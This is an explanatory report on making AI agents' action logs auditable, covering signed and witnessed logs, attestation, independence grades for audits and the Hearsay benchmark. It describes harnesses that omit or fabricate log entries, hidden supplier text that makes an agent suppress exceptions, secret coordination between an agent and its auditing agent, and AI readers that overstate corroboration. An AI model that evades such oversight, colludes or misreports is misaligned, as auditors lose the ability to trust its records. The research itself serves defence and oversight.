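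The model provider handles much of the same data as the harness. Dai and colleagues tested a similar position by keeping a ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. They compared it with the harness's own record to find what the harness had left out or added. A provider's copy could reveal that the harness logged a different recipient from the one the model requested, but not that a mail tool then looked up the wrong address.

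An independent writer's record may also contain information copied from the harness. If the mail gateway stored the harness's stated reason for each email, that reason would be no more reliable than in the harness's own log. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) deals with this by labelling entries by origin. In this design, which Ganesan has not fully built, a separate program holds the agent's credentials and records each request it signs or refuses. Editing a file needs no credential, so the program can record an edit only when the harness reports it, and it labels that entry as coming from the harness.

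### Self-recording and independent recording

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format that would show auditors whether an agent wrote its own records. It is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, not an adopted standard. In self-recording, the agent records its own actions, while in independent recording, another component records them and should sign the records with its own key. A field called recording_component identifies the writer, and if the field is missing, readers assume the agent wrote the record. The first record of each session should also state which kind of recording is in use.

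Sharif permits self-recording when an agent has no cryptographic identity or only one that it signed itself, and recommends independent recording once an outside authority has certified the agent's identity. This seems an odd place to draw the line, since an agent with no certified identity may still be able to do a lot of damage. The draft has stricter rules for systems that EU law classes as high-risk. They need a record of the decision to authorise an action before the agent sends a message or changes anything else outside itself, followed by a record of the result. These rules set the timing of the records but don't require an independent writer.

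The draft gives three examples of independent recorders: a gateway that writes a record before forwarding a request, a program beside the agent that intercepts its actions, and an outside monitor that receives notifications. Under Zhao's argument, the monitor is much weaker than the other two. If the harness sends the notifications, an email it fails to report will be missing from both logs, and the auditor again can't tell the clean March from the bad one. So a separate program with its own signing key isn't necessarily an independent source.

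Sharif also writes that an independent recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That depends on who runs the recorder, and the draft's field for naming the component doesn't show who that is.

For privacy, the format stores a hash of a tool's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. An auditor can't read an email's recipient from the hash, and can't recompute the hash from the gateway's log without the full set of parameters. To compare the two logs, the auditor would need the original data from a separate store, which the operator may also control.

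### Bypasses, shared accounts and shared administrators

A gateway's log is evidence of a complete record only if every relevant action had to go through the gateway. The firm's agent might be able to use a webmail site in a browser or contact another mail server from a command line. The firm can block these routes, but the auditor then needs evidence that the blocks were in place for all of March. Zhao lists proof "that no action bypassed every recorded path" as beyond an auditor's reach, even with good independent records.

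Ganesan's design never gives the agent the keys that a service accepts, so the agent can't make an authenticated request without the program that records it. This is stronger than asking the agent to use a gateway. The agent could still bypass the program by reaching a website that needs no login, or by using a password that somebody left in a file. The machine's administrator could also stop the program, although a regular signed signal from it should make the gap noticeable.

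Giving each agent its own credentials would also help with shared accounts. Ganesan reviewed five incidents and found that services often couldn't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it worked for. With a separate key for each agent and service, the auditor in State E could check whether the agent had sent the fourth email. However, in an analysis Ganesan cites of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, the system of grants in Zhao's example. Many operators would therefore have no log of grants to give an auditor.

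People share accounts too. Zhao's model attributes an approval from a signed-in account to the account holder, but a colleague using the holder's unlocked computer could have given it, and the server's log would be the same either way.

The hardest condition to meet is that the audited party cannot alter the second writer's records. If the same administrators run the harness and the mail gateway, they can delete the third email from both logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn of such collusion when one host runs both the agent and its recorder. They suggest using an independent recorder or registering the records in a transparency log, a public log that makes later changes detectable. They acknowledge that their architecture does not help if the operators of every part collude, or if a service refuses to record what happened.

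The separation needed depends on whom the auditor distrusts. A gateway on another machine can catch an omission by a faulty harness, even if the same people maintain both. Guarding against a dishonest administrator requires a different team to run the gateway and control its logs. Neither protects against a firm whose managers can give orders to both teams, so Figuera does not count any gateway within the operator's infrastructure as independent.

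## The case for evidence that the operator cannot control either

An operator often has something to lose from an audit. If the firm's document agent emails a client list to a journalist, the firm may lose the client. The firm also runs both the harness and the mail gateway that recorded the email. Brian Kuan, who used to work at the compliance company Vanta, sees the same conflict of interest in companies that sell agents. In a *Show HN* post (brian_kuan, July 2026), he calls their audit logs "editable and partisan". He explains in the discussion below the post that the vendor decides what the logs include, how long to keep them and what to delete.

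This view holds even if most operators are honest. Clients can't distinguish an honest firm that could have rewritten its logs from a firm that did, so the honest firm may gain by giving up some control over its evidence. When the operator and the model provider are different companies, the provider's copy of the traffic is one check on the operator. The operator can also send fingerprints of its log to a witness, run the harness on hardware that proves which code wrote a record, and accept an auditor it doesn't control.

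### A Merkle tree with eight entries

To check a hash chain against a checkpoint, a client generally has to go through the whole log, because each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. The log may be very long, and much of it may concern other clients. If the operator arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree instead, it can prove facts about the log by revealing only a few fingerprints.

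Suppose the firm's agent sends eight emails in a day, and entry 3 records the one to the journalist. The harness computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each entry, h1 to h8, and then hashes these in pairs. For example, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together.

| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Root | h12345678 |
| Fours | h1234, h5678 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

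The checkpoint is the number of entries and the root, here "8 entries, h12345678".

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is there, the operator gives the auditor the entry and three fingerprints: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 to get the root, and compare it with the checkpoint.

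If the operator had changed the journalist to the outside lawyer, step 1 would give a different h3 and step 4 a different root. The auditor can carry out these steps without seeing the other seven emails.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Say the client received a checkpoint at noon, when the log had six entries and its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. In the evening the operator sends the client the new root and three fingerprints: h1234, h56 and h78. The client combines h1234 with h56, which should give the noon root. It then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678, which should give the evening root. If both match, the first six entries haven't changed. If the operator edited entry 3 in the afternoon, no value of h1234 will produce both roots.

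These definitions come from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), which specifies public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The proofs stay short as the log grows. For a million entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 20 fingerprints and a consistency proof at most 21.

### How a witness prevents two histories

An operator can still keep two trees. The firm could build a second eight-entry tree in which entry 3 names the outside lawyer, give its root to the auditor, and give the true root to the client. Each would receive proofs that match the root they were given, and neither would notice the second tree unless they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can defeat their checks this way, and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

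A witness removes much of the need for that trust by remembering what it has already signed:

1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, stores the new checkpoint and countersigns it.
3. If the operator later sends a different root for eight entries, or a longer log that doesn't extend the stored one, the witness refuses to sign.
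4. Clients and auditors accept only checkpoints with the witness's signature.

The firm can therefore get a signature for only one of its two trees. The witness needs only counts and fingerprints, so it never sees an email. An IETF draft applies this arrangement to logs of agents' actions. It doesn't treat the log's keeper as trusted, and it has witnesses publish their signatures outside the keeper's control.

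Everything depends on remembering old roots, and transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* advises people who use a log to keep their own copies too.

The interval between checkpoints also matters. In a February 2024 message to the Sigsum mailing list, Hayden Blauzvern explained why Sigstore, a busy public log used in signing software, was hard to witness. Its root changed so often that two witnesses were unlikely to sign the same one, so Sigstore began publishing a stable checkpoint every five minutes. With the same interval, a firm that noticed the journalist's address within five minutes could still change the entry before any witness held a fingerprint of it.

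The parties also have to agree in advance which log counts. Otherwise the firm could keep two logs under different names, have both witnessed, and later produce the one it preferred.

A witness also can't detect whether the harness left something out of the log. Laurie and colleagues intend for browsers to eventually refuse certificates that don't appear in a log, which would force issuers to log every certificate. Nothing similar forces a harness to log an agent's emails, because an email arrives whether or not it was logged. A service that accepted only logged requests from agents could create similar pressure, but only for requests to that service.

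### What attestation adds

With a witness but no attestation, the firm could run a modified harness that wrote "the outside lawyer" from the start. The witness would still sign the checkpoint, since nobody had changed an existing entry.

Attestation is meant to expose the modified harness. The harness runs in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the machine's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and settings in the enclave and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, the auditor compares this fingerprint with the published one for the approved harness and confirms that the key used to sign log entries belongs to that code. The auditor also checks the signature and inclusion proof of each important entry, and checks that the witnessed roots are consistent.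 If every check passes, the approved code wrote the entries and nobody has changed them since.

The auditor then trusts the chip and its manufacturer. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust, and they acknowledge past side-channel attacks on enclaves, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. The assumption is bigger than usual when the operator is the suspect, because the operator may physically possess the machine.

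Even with perfect hardware, attestation proves which code ran, not that it behaved correctly. If an approved harness has a bug that records the wrong recipient, the record will still be attested. The fingerprint also has to cover the right things. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a safety package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and gave no warning. Attesting the package alone would not have revealed this, so they want auditors to check the rules actually loaded at run time.

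Researchers are also developing verifiable inference, which would prove mathematically that a particular model produced an output. Ghanem and Al-Bander say it isn't ready for production use with frontier models.

### Three kinds of independence

Outside evidence doesn't help much if the auditor can't or won't use it properly. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade the independence of an audit in three respects, each from 0 to 3. The *principal* grade depends on who controls the auditor. The *substrate* grade depends on which components the auditor's AI shares with the agent, such as the model and its tools, because systems that share components tend to fail together. The *evidence* grade depends on who could have altered the records unnoticed.

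| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, with shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a Merkle log with an outside witness |
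| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays | No shared learned component, and an independent route to the data | Signed and witnessed records from attested code |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets grade 0 if the auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events. If either side won't disclose its components, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. An AI system may do much of the work at any grade, but a named human with the authority to withhold the opinion must issue it.

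Each evidence grade detects everything the grade below it does, and more.

| Tampering | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes its own record | No | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The operator or host rewrites the log | No | No | Detected | Detected |
| The provider rewrites records after committing to them | No | No | Detected | Detected |
| The provider fabricates records before committing to them | No | No | No | Detected |
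| Someone compromises the secure hardware or its keys | No | No | No | No |

This scale seems to undervalue records from a second writer. An ordinary unsigned delivery log kept by the journalist's mail company could prove that the email arrived, and the firm couldn't alter it. The log would still get at most grade 1 under Ghanem and Al-Bander's decision rule, because it has no signature or witness. A sealed log from the firm's own harness could get grade 2 even if it omitted the email.

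They do address omissions, but outside the grades. Besides their example of readings cut off at eight megabytes, they report that the same provider found 298 web pages whose fingerprints had changed between observations. In 294 cases the page was still the same length, so checking only the length would have missed nearly every change. Better protection of the records would not have revealed either problem.

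Ghanem and Al-Bander explain that coverage can't be a fifth grade of evidence because an attested record may be partial and a complete record may be open to tampering, so neither is always better. Under their protocol, a record without a scope statement can support conclusions only about what it captured. The audit report must also give the share of important records that declare their scope.

### An internal audit that surfaces 5.9%

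Ghanem and Al-Bander work through an example in which a company's agent matches invoices against purchase orders and delivery receipts, and flags exceptions. The company's internal audit team repeats the matching on the provider's logs, using a second agent with the same model family and data connections. This arrangement gets grade 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0.

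They consider four kinds of fault:

- text hidden in a supplier's note that makes the agent suppress an exception
- a duplicate invoice with altered payment details
- an operator who rewrites the log of exceptions afterwards
- secret coordination between the agent and the auditing agent

Their model multiplies three numbers: the chance that the auditing agent catches a fault the first agent missed, the chance that the audit team reports it, and a value that is 1 if the evidence is good enough to reveal that kind of fault and 0 if it isn't.

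Take 1,000 hidden instructions or duplicate invoices. The model assumes that each agent misses 10%, so the first agent misses 100. It also assumes that 90% of those misses come from shared components, which means that the auditing agent misses the same 90. It catches nearly all of the other 10, or 9.9 on average. The team reports 60% of what the agent catches:

0.099 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.059

The audit therefore finds 5.9% of the faults of these two kinds that the first agent missed. It finds none of the rewritten logs or secret coordination, because in the model, detecting either one requires tamper-evident records. Adding more agents of the same family would hardly help, since they would all miss the same 90 faults.

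The 5.9% follows from numbers that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and nobody has measured it in an audit. If the shared portion of misses is 80% to 95% and the team reports 40% to 80% of findings, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human team finds on its own, which could be a lot.

The zeros depend on the assumption about evidence, not on the 90% or the 60%. That assumption is reasonable for a rewritten log if the operator can replace every copy, but it is less convincing for secret coordination, because an auditor might find traces of it in unaltered provider logs.

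The closest thing to data behind the substrate grades is Guneet Kohli's study of nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges' errors were so similar that their nine votes gave about as much information as two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander use this result to set the shared portion of misses at 46% for grade 2. But the judges in the study scored generated text and didn't audit agents. Some faults may also be hard for every judge, and Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that correlations between pairs of judges can't show how many errors all of them would make.

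### Whether the lowest grade is a fair summary

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue for using the lowest grade because someone who wants an undeserved favorable audit opinion needs to defeat only one kind of independence. A captured auditor will sign anything, and falsified evidence can mislead an honest auditor. An average would let a strong grade hide a weak one.

The argument works only if a 2 for principal means about as much as a 2 for evidence, and nothing guarantees that it does. The three scales are ordinal, so they rank options without measuring how far apart they are. Principal grade 0, for example, covers both an agent that reviews itself and operators who review their own agent. If someone split these into grades 0 and 1 and moved every higher principal grade up by one, an audit with a principal grade of 1 and other grades of 2 and 3 would now have a principal grade of 2. Its overall grade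 would rise from 1 to 2 although nothing about the audit had changed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander test the rule against their own model. The table gives some of their results. The worst case is the detection rate for the kind of fault the audit is least likely to detect.

| Audit | Grades (principal, substrate, evidence) | Lowest grade | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
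| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal team, separate technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk uses | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, separate technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

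Two audits with grade 1 have worst cases of 0% and 51.6%, so audits with the same grade can differ widely. The internal team with attested records also does better than the proposed minimum for high-risk uses, despite having a lower grade. This result depends on a generous assumption about the top substrate grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander also tried a stricter reading, under which the internal team's worst case falls to 30.6%.

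Across all 64 possible combinations, the lowest grade overstated worst-case protection in 26.6% of cases, and the average did so in 92.2%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6%, but understated it more often. Averaging therefore looks like a bad idea, at least if the model is roughly right. But the same invented numbers produced both the grades' supposed value and the test, so this can't show that the lowest grade predicts anything about real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish all three grades and treat the overall grade as a summary, which seems sensible because a reader who sees "3, 3, 1" at least knows to ask about the evidence.

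### Separating the roles

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe how different organisations could divide the work of producing this evidence. Their paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document at the IETF with no official standing. They published the first version in May 2026 under the title *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* and revised it in September.

The user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records. An auditing service converts these records to a common format, signs them with its own key and registers them with a transparency log, all before they leave the environment where the agent runs. An audit store keeps the full records, and an attestation service can attest to the code that produced them. The auditor then compares the records with what the user asked for and what the agent had permission to do. According to Kühlewind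 and Birkholz, attestation shows that a record is authentic, and the transparency log shows that it existed as claimed.

For the document agent, the firm's software might record the employee's request and the agent's actions, and the recipient's mail company might record the delivery. An outside auditing service could sign these records and register their fingerprints. The firm could still delete its own copies, but it couldn't replace them without being detected.

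The draft's weakness here is that it lets one organisation take several roles. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that accountability requires an independent auditing service, yet they allow the agent's host to record the agent. Their two remedies for collusion, an independent recorder or a transparency log, aren't equivalent. Registering a record in the log prevents the host from changing it later, but doesn't stop a dishonest host from registering a false record in the first place.

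The September version adds a less resource-intensive option in which each agent keeps its own store and sends its records to the agent it is dealing with. A second party then has a copy, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this option requires more trust in whoever runs each agent than an outside store would.

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group, with Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle as fellow proponents. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the September revision of the proposal is still a draft by two individuals.

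### A practical attempt: halo-record

Kuan's *halo-record* (2026) is an open-source package that vendors can already install. It runs inside the agent's process and adds a line to a hash-chained log for each tool call, model call, use of data and approval. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw inputs. Customers can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. A witness, if the vendor uses one, receives only the number of records and the latest fingerprint.

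Zorz (2026) reports in *Halo-record* that early users were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. Kuan told Zorz that vendors would adopt it because it helps them close deals. He said that a vendor that hands over its own logs and asks for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". He also expected pressure from insurers and from new standards that require tamper-evident logs.

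A vendor that holds the chain itself could edit a record and recompute the chain. The documentation's claim that such a chain proves nobody edited or reordered the records is therefore too strong, as commenters on Kuan's post suspected.

The documentation also overstates what a witness does when it describes one as the way to prove completeness. The witness's count can reveal a record that the vendor deleted later, but not one that the recorder never wrote. The recorder runs in the agent's process, so a vendor could also change or disable it. Kuan replied to one commenter that customers would notice a missed checkpoint. That helps them catch a vendor that stops publishing, but it doesn't reveal a single missing record in a log that still arrives on time.

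Another commenter described a system in which the vendor commits beforehand to a list of what it will deliver and the customer checks the result against it. Kuan answered that this makes every customer a witness, and that the check catches missing work but not actions that aren't on the list. A vendor could do the promised work, log every step of it, and separately copy the customer's data.

### Cost, collusion and new trusted parties

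A witness stores a few numbers and checks a short proof, and it can do this every few minutes instead of for every entry, so cost is an unconvincing reason to do without one. A public blockchain can also serve as a witness. losfair's *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes a program that accepts a new root only with a valid consistency proof from the old one. The program runs on a secondary network that was about 20 to 100 times cheaper than Ethereum itself at the time.

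Attestation is probably a larger burden, because operators need suitable hardware and have to publish a new fingerprint whenever they change the harness. They could reserve it for actions that can do serious damage.

Better evidence also reduces privacy, because it tends to mean more records that nobody can erase. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering even just a hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend making only the important records tamper-evident.

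Collusion is a more serious objection. If the firm persuades its witness to sign both trees, the witness no longer protects the client and the auditor. Using several witnesses helps if each checkpoint needs enough of their signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and a checkpoint needs three signatures. If two honest witnesses see only the true tree and two see only the false one, a single dishonest witness can get both trees accepted by signing both. If a checkpoint needs four signatures, any two accepted trees must have at least three witnesses in common, so three would have to cheat. However, two witnesses going offline would then stop new checkpoints. A witness that signs two different roots for the same log and the same number of entries also leaves proof of its dishonesty, but someone has to compare the roots to discover it.

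More witnesses don't help if the firm and the recipient's mail company agree to hide an email before anyone records it. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the parties don't collude in ways their grades don't reflect.

This approach replaces trust in the operator with trust in a witness and a chip maker, but the witness needs much less trust. It can't read the emails, and it can't forge an entry without the operator's help. It has to remember old checkpoints and refuse new ones that are inconsistent with them. Trust in the chip maker is harder to replace, because an auditor has little chance of checking the hardware and there are few manufacturers to choose from.

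A commenter on Kuan's post argued that a customer who receives each log entry immediately doesn't need a paid third party. This is right for a single customer, since the firm's client could keep the checkpoints itself. An outside witness becomes useful when several clients, an auditor and perhaps a regulator need to know that they have all seen the same log and don't want to keep comparing their copies.

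It is less clear who that witness would be. Another commenter complained that no well-known organisation hosts one, and Kuan agreed, suggesting an audit firm or a standards body. He plans to fund halo-record by running a hosted witness himself. If vendors pay for it, the witness will get its income from the companies it is supposed to check, much like an auditor with principal grade 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that auditors with grade 3, whom a third party appoints and pays, barely exist.

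## Tests of sealed logs, careful readers and second writers

Zhao proved that a seal cannot show that a log is complete. The proof does not address how often harnesses get their records wrong in practice, or whether a careful reader would notice. *Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, provides the fullest evidence on both questions. It tests three ways to check a harness's record: the harness's own seal, a careful reader, and a ledger kept by software outside the harness.

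### The design of Hearsay

The benchmark consists of 14 small software repairs. Eight reproduce failures from production incidents, such as a trial-run option that changes data anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of bugs in open-source code. Dai and colleagues ran five open-source coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) twice on each task, for at most seven minutes a run. These 140 runs used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 runs on three of the harnesses used OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

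Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and a group of human volunteers read the resulting records. Each volunteer worked on one part of the study. Every reader received the file that the harness had left behind, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written. Readers had to say what steps the agent took, what the fault was, whether the agent fixed it, and whether anyone had altered the record. The models also had to quote evidence for each answer, and a program then traced every quotation to its author.

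Dai and colleagues registered their procedures and predictions in advance, with a few exceptions that they list. Of 59 predictions about the later experiments, 45 were correct as written, and they report all the failures.

### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

Dai and colleagues had a model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and look for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. It found none. Thirteen frameworks had nothing similar, and the other three had only an append-only log that the software wrote about itself, in one case with a checksum. A model from another company also found no independently checkable record.

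No person rechecked this finding, although two volunteers rechecked some of the model's other verdicts and agreed with 26 of 33, just short of the 80% that Dai and colleagues had required. The sample leaves out closed products, and four of the sixteen projects were nearly dormant. The review also describes only what developers ship, and some deployments may differ because an operator can put a gateway around any of these frameworks. Still, the research literature gives little reason to expect better. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of work on tracing agents' actions, did not find tamper-evident or attested guarantees in the descriptions it reviewed.

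To see what a seal would contribute, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a model reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because a seal exposes only later edits, and nobody made any.

### What careful readers noticed

The models acting as readers named the fault in 74% to 91% of the Claude Sonnet 5 runs when they had the record, but in no more than 17% when they had only the final code.

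The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each reported far more corroboration than it had, even by a lenient standard. Dai and colleagues count a quotation as corroborated if it comes from anything other than the agent's own words, including tool output that the harness saved.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
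|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 might have had an advantage in reading runs it had also driven. It did slightly worse at naming the fault in the other two sets, with 83% and 88%. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues predicted that it would again overstate its corroborated evidence by at least 10 points, and the gap was 30 points.

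Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, found a similar weakness using logs from a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account on it, and cited its source only as "in-3". The researchers withheld the table that linked such labels to documents. One model still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases where the answer depended on that table. It guessed right 22 times, so a test that checked only whether answers were correct would have scored it highly. Both models gave more supported answers when they had the table. A harness that lets its agent cite sources by label should therefore save the table with the log.

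To test whether models could detect tampering, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy, keeping the changes hard to spot. The models then saw each original beside its altered copy. Claude Sonnet 5 picked the altered one 57.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 60.9%, but only DeepSeek's result was significantly better than chance. Clumsier tampering would presumably be easier to notice.

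Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records in the table, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Even Claude Sonnet 5's false-alarm rate of 5% is a problem if tampering is rare. Suppose an auditor gives it 1,000 records, of which 10 have been altered. At the rates in the table, it would flag about 5 of the altered records and about 50 of the 990 unaltered ones. The auditor would have to investigate about 55 records to find 5 altered ones, and would miss the other 5.

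Missing entries were especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether each record from the aider test was a faithful account of the run. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both models did better with the added sentence, which Claude Sonnet 5 caught every time and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 11 times out of 14. That sentence mentioned a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the record, which gave the models a reason to be suspicious. Yet when Claude Sonnet 5 was asked what had happened, it quoted that false sentence as the agent's report in all 14 runs.

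Stronger models may well do better than these three, mostly by noticing contradictions, but that won't help with a missing entry that contradicts nothing.

### Evidence that harnesses lose by accident

Dai and colleagues also found that some records gave a false impression even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of the 28 GPT-5.5 runs, the unmodified harness saved a record that lacked tool calls. Of the 412 calls the model sent, 37 were missing. Of these, 21 had been sent in a reply with other calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and 2 are unexplained.

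The missing calls matter to an auditor who wants to know what the agent tried to do, though they may not matter to one who only wants to know what it did, since the harness refused nearly all of them. If the firm's document agent had asked to email a competitor in one of those refused replies, its record would not show the attempt.

The amount of missing evidence also depended on the model. The checks found misleading SWE-agent records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5, where they missed four more. An operator that had tested its logging thoroughly could start losing entries after switching models, even if the harness stayed the same.

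Across all three sets, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of them, aider wrote two, and the other three harnesses wrote none. Five harnesses are too few to estimate how common the problem is. But *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for a standard session log, assumes that a modern harness "records the run in full", and that assumption is clearly unsafe.

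A harness can also lose information before the model sees it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes an agent that searches Linux system records for the causes of faults. Its harness cut long tool results at a fixed point and destroyed a third of all results before they reached the model. One list of containers reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while the list next to it reached the model 99.3% of the time. An auditor who knew only what the tool had produced might blame the model for ignoring a list it never received. An auditor could make the same mistake with some of the DeepSeek runs, in which Cline shortened long outputs to 8,000 characters for the model but saved the full text in its record.

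Commercial products have had gaps too. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without the audit log showing it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that Korman found the gap by chance while testing another product, but that a user could also cause it deliberately. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) specifies that the log recorded the interaction but omitted the file's name. Microsoft fixed the fault in August but told Korman it had no plans to disclose it. Customers would have struggled to find the gap themselves because, by design, the log records Copilot's reading of a file as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access.

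A complete record can still lose content before a judge sees it. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied software that turns agents' records into text for AI judges. The software copied the agents' messages but dropped every tool call, which left 53 of 60 judged steps blank. The text still matched its stored hash, because the software had computed the hash after dropping the calls.

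None of the five AI judges identified the missing calls. One abstained on every blank step that contained an error. The other four often judged steps they couldn't see, and each marked between 7 and 22 of the 27 correct blank steps as errors. The missing calls also distorted Xia and colleagues' measurement of how much one judge's verdicts changed when it saw the rest of the run. With the calls missing, seeing the rest of the run raised the judge's count of reported errors by 13 more on the wrong steps than on the correct ones. After the researchers restored the calls, that difference fell to 2.

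### Comparing two accounts in both directions

The remedy that Dai and colleagues tested puts one recorder where the harness calls the model and another where it acts on the machine. A harness has to do both to get anything done.

All traffic between the harness and the model goes through a separate program that logs each request and reply. Another program logs each process that starts on the machine, its exit code, and each file that changes. Both write to a ledger outside the harness. The ledger's entries form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one. A third program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, so any later edit will show.

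Another program then splits the record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, one tool call's arguments or one tool output. The program compares these with the ledger in both directions. A unit in the ledger but not in the record is something the harness left out. A unit in the record but not in the ledger is something it added or changed. The firm's document agent might produce a comparison like this:

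| Outside ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to email the summary to the outside lawyer | Same | None |
| Model asks to email the client list to a journalist | No entry | Omission |
| No entry | Model reports that it checked the recipient's address | Fabrication |
| Mail tool reports "delivery delayed" | Mail tool reports "delivered" | Rewrite |

As in a financial audit, the record and the ledger need to be checked against each other in both directions. Looking up each entry of the record in the ledger would not reveal the email to the journalist, because it is missing from the record. That check would reveal the invented report about the address, which starting from the ledger would miss because the ledger has no entry for it.

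Programmers can easily forget to check a one-to-one match in both directions. In the study by Xia and colleagues, two checking programs were supposed to confirm that tool calls and tool results matched one to one. Different writers built them separately from the same plan. Both programs checked that every call had a result, but neither checked that every result had a call, so both accepted a result that belonged to no call. Three of the 19 faults that Xia and colleagues later planted were of this kind, and only a check that every result had a call stopped them.

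The comparison needs a set of rules for each harness, because each saves its record in its own format. It also needs exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model. The rules took 15 to 26 lines of code per format, and the rest of the system took about 230.

### How well the comparison worked

Dai and colleagues ran a series of tests that came closer and closer to an auditor's situation.

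| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing false records as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the original record available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 or 1 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
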